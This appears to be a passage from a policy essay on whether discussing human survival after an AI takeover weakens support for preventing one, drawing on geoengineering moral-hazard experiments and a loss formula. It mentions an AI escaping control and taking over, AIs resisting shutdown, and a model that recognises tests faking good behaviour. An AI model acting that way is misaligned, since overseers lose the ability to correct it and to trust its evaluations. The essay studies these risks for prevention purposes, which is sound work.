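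The trial would need far more people than most of these studies. If 45% of participants would normally take a given action, researchers would need about 4,300 people on each side of a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of three percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Every participant counts in both comparisons, so 8,600 people are enough for the whole trial. Testing whether the two claims together do more than the sum of their separate effects would take about four times as many, or 35,000.

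With 8,600 people, the trial would have a margin of error of about two percentage points on each comparison, so a result near zero would rule out all but a very small effect from a single message. About 1,400 people would see each of the three versions of the survival claim, enough to detect differences of around five points between versions.

The effects on policy preferences that Battiston and colleagues found had disappeared about two months later, so the researchers should survey everyone again after a month and recruit enough people to allow for dropouts. They could also send some participants the same message every week, which would be closer to how people encounter famous technologists' opinions. At the end, they should tell anyone who read that a takeover is unstoppable that experts disagree.

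The hardest result to interpret would be a fall in support for prevention among people who fully understood the survival claim. Someone who cares only about human survival, and is now convinced that humans would survive, is consistent in supporting prevention less. To distinguish that person from someone who overlooked the loss of control, the researchers would need to ask participants, before they read anything, how much they care about survival, comfort and freedom.

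A sample of the public also leaves out the people whose resignation to the risk might matter most, such as engineers at AI companies and officials who negotiate agreements on AI. Researchers could run the same trial on them, but with 300 people in each group they could reliably detect only changes of about 11 percentage points or more.

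## Planning for life after a takeover without weakening prevention

Until somebody runs a trial like that, people who want to plan for an AI takeover have to guess whether talking about their plans makes one more likely. In this work, called damage limitation, they try to find out what would make the AI in charge more likely to spare people and treat them well if prevention fails.

### What the work would involve

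Almost all of this work has to happen before a takeover, because nobody could retrain the AI afterwards. Researchers would decide which traits they would want in an AI that had escaped control, then look for training methods that make those traits more common. One such trait is a lack of spite, meaning the AI doesn't enjoy frustrating or hurting others. Another is a wish for people to get what they want by their own standards, which would give the AI a reason not to "improve" them beyond recognition. An AI with modest wants would also have less use for the land and energy people need.

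Developers can already study how training data and methods change a model's personality. Models trained only on games where one player's gain is another's loss might be more spiteful. If so, developers could add games that reward cooperation. As a last resort, they could train several models in different ways and release the one that behaved best in tests, although a model that recognised the tests could fake good behaviour.

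Some of these traits might be easier to instil than corrigibility, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being shut down but no general reason to be spiteful. Damage limitation might therefore succeed where prevention fails. The main difficulty is that no test can give a present-day model unchallenged power, so developers would have to trust that a trait they saw in small tests would last.

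Some measures have nothing to do with the AI's character. Greenblatt points out in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, for instance through a pandemic, and that measures that don't stop a takeover in the long run could still reduce those deaths.

One of Greenblatt's readers objected that getting an AI to keep caring about humans once it is superintelligent requires most of alignment to go right. Developers who managed that would also have prevented the takeover. Davidson writes, in the essay that Forethought republished, that AI values are much less certain than human ones, so even if AIs are better on average, one that takes over could be worse than a human who does.

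Suppose again that half of all candidate AIs care about people, and that caring AIs take over 10% of the time and indifferent ones 30%. If better training raised the share of caring AIs to 60%, the chance of a takeover would fall from 20% to 18%, and the chance that the AI in charge cared about people would rise from 25% to 33%. If caring AIs never took over, as the reader expects, the same training would cut the chance of a takeover from 15% to 12% but would not improve people's lives after one. So if the objection is right, this kind of damage limitation would still help prevent takeovers.

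The two aims can also conflict. An AI that cares strongly about people might decide that they would be better off if it were in charge. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants its AI model to have, addresses this by asking the model to have good values but, for now, to put human oversight above its own ethics. It gives the reason that training may have left the model with flawed values that it doesn't know about. It also counts a global takeover by AIs with goals contrary to humanity's among the most catastrophic outcomes. Under this arrangement, good values would matter most if oversight failed.

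### Insurance that covers part of the loss

Planning for an AI takeover is much like buying fire insurance. People who insure a house don't expect it to burn down, and they still fit smoke alarms. It would be strange for someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 20% to make no plans for one, especially when researchers have hardly explored how to limit the damage.

One fear is that planning for life after a takeover makes one sound tolerable, as the survival claims do. Another is that it makes a takeover sound inevitable, since people usually prepare for things they expect. A third is that it takes researchers and money away from prevention.

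Insurers have long dealt with a version of the first fear. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* defines moral hazard as the lack of incentive to guard against a risk when one is protected from its consequences. A common remedy is a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer still has to pay. Damage limitation leaves people with the equivalent of a very large deductible, because those who survive a takeover have still lost control over their future. It will weaken their reasons for prevention most if nobody tells them about this loss.

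### How much extra takeover risk would cancel the gain

The loss formula used to compare survival estimates can also show how much harm careless talk could do before it outweighed the benefit. In words, it is

loss = P(takeover) × [P(extinction given takeover) + P(survival given takeover) × d],

where d is how bad disempowerment is compared with extinction. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover and, following Greenblatt's estimate, a 25% chance of extinction if it happens. Suppose also that damage limitation cuts the second figure to 20%.

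For someone who counts only extinction, d is 0, and the loss falls from 5% (20% × 25%) to 4% (20% × 20%). If talk of damage limitation also made a takeover more likely, a rise in that chance from 20% to 25% would cancel the gain, because 25% × 20% is also 5%.

If disempowerment is half as bad as extinction, the loss is 20% × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 12.5%, without damage limitation and 12% with it. An increase in the chance of a takeover from 20% to 12.5% ÷ 0.6, or about 20.8%, would cancel that gain. If disempowerment is as bad as extinction, damage limitation has no benefit, because the loss is 20% either way.

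| How bad disempowerment is (d) | Loss without damage limitation | Loss with it | Takeover chance at which the gain is gone | Prevention that would do as much good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4% | 25% | Cutting the takeover chance to 16% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 12% | 20.8% | Cutting it to 19.2% |
| 0.9 | 18.5% | 18.4% | 20.1% | Cutting it to 19.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | No gain to lose | None needed |

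The last column shows how much lost prevention would cancel out the benefit of planning for survival. With d at 0.5, cutting the chance of extinction by one-fifth is worth the same as lowering the chance of a takeover by 0.8 percentage points. A researcher who could do either should therefore compare the two, instead of assuming that planning for survival takes nothing away from prevention.

Damage limitation looks better if it also improves survivors' lives. Suppose it left the chance of extinction at 25% but lowered d from 0.5 to 0.4. The loss would fall from 12.5% to 11%, and the gain would disappear only if the chance of a takeover rose to 22.7%. This small improvement in survivors' treatment would reduce the loss by three times as much as the cut in extinction. How far d can fall depends on why disempowerment is bad. A kinder AI could relieve hunger or fear, but on Sparrow's view it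 couldn't restore freedom.

If survivors would suffer so much that d was 1.5, saving more people would raise the loss from 27.5% to 28%. Anyone worried about this should prioritize work to prevent spite over work that only makes survival more likely.

It's much harder to say how far talk of survival could raise the chance of a takeover. Suppose it lowered support for prevention by 3 points, about as much as the optimistic message about jobs did in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, and each point lost made a takeover 0.1 percentage points more likely. The chance of a takeover would then be 20.3%. Damage limitation would still be worthwhile for people who put d below about 0.76, and harmful for those who put it higher. The 0.1 figure is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

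### Backup plans for the climate

Researchers have spent years studying a similar worry about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the stratosphere. It would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so critics fear that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions.

Merk and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested this by giving 658 Germans €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. People who had read only about climate change bought 4.0 offsets on average, while those who had also read about spraying particles bought 4.6, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjusting for attitudes and background, the researchers found a statistically significant increase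 of about 0.8 offsets.

The adjusted figure is less reliable than it looks, because Merk and colleagues asked about some of those attitudes after people had read the texts, which could have changed the answers. They also excluded almost half of the 1,262 people who finished, most of them for answering in under 12 minutes. But they found no sign that hearing about the backup reduced people's efforts, even among those who thought it would work. Of those who read about it, 42% said it made them more alarmed about climate change and 3% said it made them less alarmed. Merk and colleagues suggest that many people saw the backup itself as a threat and bought offsets to avoid needing it.

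Later experiments with more people mostly found no effect in either direction. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, let 2,284 Americans donate to climate charities from money they had earned. Information about geoengineering made no detectable difference to their donations, their clicks on petition links or their support for a carbon tax, and statistical tests ruled out a meaningfully large effect. Merk and Wagner (2023) tested appeals from an American environmental charity on about 340,000 people on Facebook. Mentioning geoengineering neither motivated nor discouraged people, except when the messenger or the wording was extreme.

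Wording also affected how people responded to solar geoengineering. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (2025) reports a survey of 2,509 Americans in which describing geoengineering as promising but risky did not significantly change support for cutting emissions. People who read the description became less confident that technology could solve climate change without emission cuts. In an earlier American experiment, a very optimistic description, suggesting that "we wouldn't have to do much more", lowered support for cutting emissions, while a moderate one did not. Presenting geoengineering as a disaster also lowered support.

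Research on climate adaptation, or preparing for a warmer climate with measures such as flood defences, has found similar results. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) had people read a news article about an irrigation technology. When the article presented the technology as protection against drought, political moderates gave climate change a higher priority. A second experiment did not reproduce this effect, but neither experiment found evidence that discussing adaptation reduces support for cutting emissions.

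Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, showed Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers a video about cover crops, which are planted to protect the soil. Farmers who saw the crops presented as a way to adapt to climate change supported national emission targets for agriculture more than those who saw no video. But judging by their later subsidy applications, the video did not lead more of them to plant cover crops.

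The most worrying result for damage limitation comes from Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*. They had people play a game in which everyone gains from cutting emissions but each player does better by leaving the effort to others. Adding geoengineering generally made players cooperate more. But as the researchers made it more effective and its results more certain, players cut emissions less, and those who stood to gain most from geoengineering tended to reduce their efforts. This suggests that people can hear about an unreliable backup without putting less effort into prevention, but may do less if they think the backup will work.

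Shin and Milkman (2016), in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, studied whether having a backup plan for a personal goal reduces effort. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Making a Backup Plan*, merely thinking through a backup plan may lead people to try less hard at their main goal and so make them less likely to reach it. The researchers expect this only when success depends on effort rather than luck or innate skill, according to the Wisconsin School of Business. Shin advises doing everything you can for the main goal before making a backup plan.

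That advice doesn't work for AI, because developers can shape an AI's character only before it takes over. But a field can assign prevention and planning to different people, so those who work only on prevention don't have to spend their days imagining life after a takeover.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

People can prevent climate change and AI takeover only by acting together, and a backup for either deals with the consequences instead of the cause. The fear that seems to have motivated Merk's participants might also motivate people who learn that researchers are planning for life under a machine government. They may find the plan alarming and want to make sure that nobody needs it.

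But the experiments that found no harm mostly described geoengineering with its risks included. Survival claims about AI are usually closer to the optimistic description that lowered support. When Musk says that AI will find humans too interesting to kill, or Gawdat says that it will love them, they describe a backup that works well and that nobody has to build. Judging by the game that Cherry and colleagues ran, that kind of backup is the most likely to make people put less effort into prevention.

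The harm from weakening prevention would also be harder to repair. Governments that relied too much on geoengineering could start cutting emissions again later, at great expense, but people would have no such chance after an AI takeover. Most people have also thought much less about AI takeover than about emissions, so their views on it are less settled and a message could change them more easily.

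Nearly all of these experiments tested ordinary citizens, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Merk and colleagues warn that their findings don't show how politicians or interest groups would respond. In a mailing-list reply to the survey of 2,509 Americans, Olaf Corry objected that its conclusion relied on the not very solid assumption that the public's view is a key factor in whether countries cut emissions. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* predicts that vested interests will exploit geoengineering as another reason to do too little. Gunderson (2019), in *The Political Economy of Geoengineering as Plan B*, asks whose interests it serves to call the technology a "Plan B".

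This objection is stronger for AI because a few companies and governments make most of the decisions that affect the risk of a takeover, and the companies profit from continuing development. An executive under pressure to stop training a dangerous model could say that the company has also trained it to be kind. The company's critics might not be able to check this, and the executive would need to persuade only a regulator or a board, not the public.

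It might be impossible to tell, even in hindsight, how much harm such excuses do. People once had the same worry about adapting to climate change, and SRM360's *Facts and Myths* notes that nobody can know whether the growing attention to adaptation reduced efforts to cut emissions, because there is no world without that attention to compare with ours.

### Four choices of wording

Speakers can discuss survival after a takeover without making the takeover sound inevitable or harmless. The table gives a faulty sentence and a corrected one for each of four choices.

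| Choice | Faulty | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| "If" or "when" | "When AI takes over, we'll need it to like us." | "If an AI ever took over, we would need it to care about us." |
| Extinction or loss of control | "AI probably won't wipe us out." | "An AI takeover might not kill everyone, but the survivors would never get control back." |
| Naming the probability | "My P(doom) is only 5%." | "I think there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover and a 5% chance that it kills everyone." |
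| What people can still do | "We should get ready for life under AI." | "Governments can still stop companies from building AI they can't control. In case that fails, developers should also train AI to treat people well." |

Saying "when AI takes over" presents a possible takeover as a forecast, even in a sentence about something else. Listeners seldom argue with the "when" because the speaker hasn't stated it as a claim. Research on restrictions by Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons suggests that saying "if" instead might also make people more willing to resist a takeover.

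Shortening a text can easily remove the condition its claims depend on. Greenblatt's notes open by asking the reader to suppose that misaligned AIs take over, but the subtitle omits this condition: "Large fractions of people will die, but literal human extinction seems unlikely". Someone who saw only the subtitle could take it as a prediction that billions will die. However, the subtitle mentions the deaths before the reassurance, which makes it hard to quote as good news.

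"AI probably won't wipe us out" can be true but misleading, because many listeners will take it to mean that AI probably won't do anything terrible. The repaired version includes what people would lose even if they survived. This is the most important of the four repairs for anyone who thinks disempowerment would be very bad, because on that view the gain from damage limitation is so small that a slight loss of support for prevention would cancel it.

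Anyone quoting a risk figure needs to state what it measures. With the figures above, the same person could honestly report a 5% chance of extinction, a 20% chance of losing control or a 10% chance that a given person dies, and listeners would come away with very different impressions. A speaker with room for only one figure should choose the 20%, because prevention aims to stop a takeover. If the figure is a guess, the speaker should make that clear, for instance by giving a range such as 10% to 30%.

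Some direct evidence supports mentioning what people can still do. One group in the survey of 2,509 Americans read about geoengineering alone, and another read about it after a message on the main steps for cutting emissions. The second group believed more strongly that cutting emissions would limit warming. A speaker who brings up damage limitation should therefore also discuss prevention, preferably first.

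Researchers have not tested these particular sentences, and who says them may matter more than how they are worded. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024), an experiment with 2,000 American voters, reactions depended far more on whether the message came from the voter's own party than on how it described geoengineering. The head of an AI company may still seem to be making excuses even after saying "if" and giving a probability. A known critic of the companies could probably discuss survival with less risk of seeming complacent.

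### Candour or a simple warning

Some people who want to prevent a takeover would leave the possibility of survival out of their warnings. A warning such as "AI could kill everyone" is short, easy to remember and hard to turn into reassurance. Greenblatt himself thinks moderate disagreements about the death toll should barely change what people do, so a campaigner can reasonably ask why the public needs to hear about them. The AI Impacts poll also gives some evidence that qualifying a warning weakens it.

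The argument for candour is partly about accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares can honestly say that everyone would die because they think survival is extremely unlikely, but that claim would be dishonest from someone who agrees with Greenblatt that at least some people would survive about three takeovers in four. People who are old or ill and are weighing the danger of AI against the cures it might bring also need an honest estimate of how likely a takeover is to kill them.

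Candour also protects a speaker's credibility. If a campaigner says that everyone will certainly die, opponents can easily reply by quoting a safety researcher who disagrees. Listeners may then dismiss the rest of the warning, including the part about losing control of AI, on which Greenblatt, Levin and Yudkowsky agree. Nobody appears to have measured how much trust a speaker would lose this way.

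Exaggerating how bad survival would be has a similar problem. Some speakers might be tempted to describe every surviving human as a prisoner or a farm animal to keep support for prevention high. An AI might treat people that way, but no one knows that it would. The experiment in which a disastrous picture of geoengineering lowered support for cutting emissions also suggests that the tactic could backfire.

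Much of the conflict disappears if the simple warning is about losing control instead of dying. "AI could take control from us for good, and it might kill us all" is almost as short as "AI could kill everyone". It is true on both Greenblatt's and Yudkowsky's figures, and a later discussion of survival wouldn't contradict it.

Someone who has more time, or who is asked directly whether humans would survive, can add, "Some of us might live through it. If it happens, I think there's about a one in four chance that everyone dies, and nobody knows how the survivors would live. That's why I want to prevent it." Evading the question would do more damage than giving the number, because the listener would learn both that survival is possible and that the speaker had hoped to avoid saying so.
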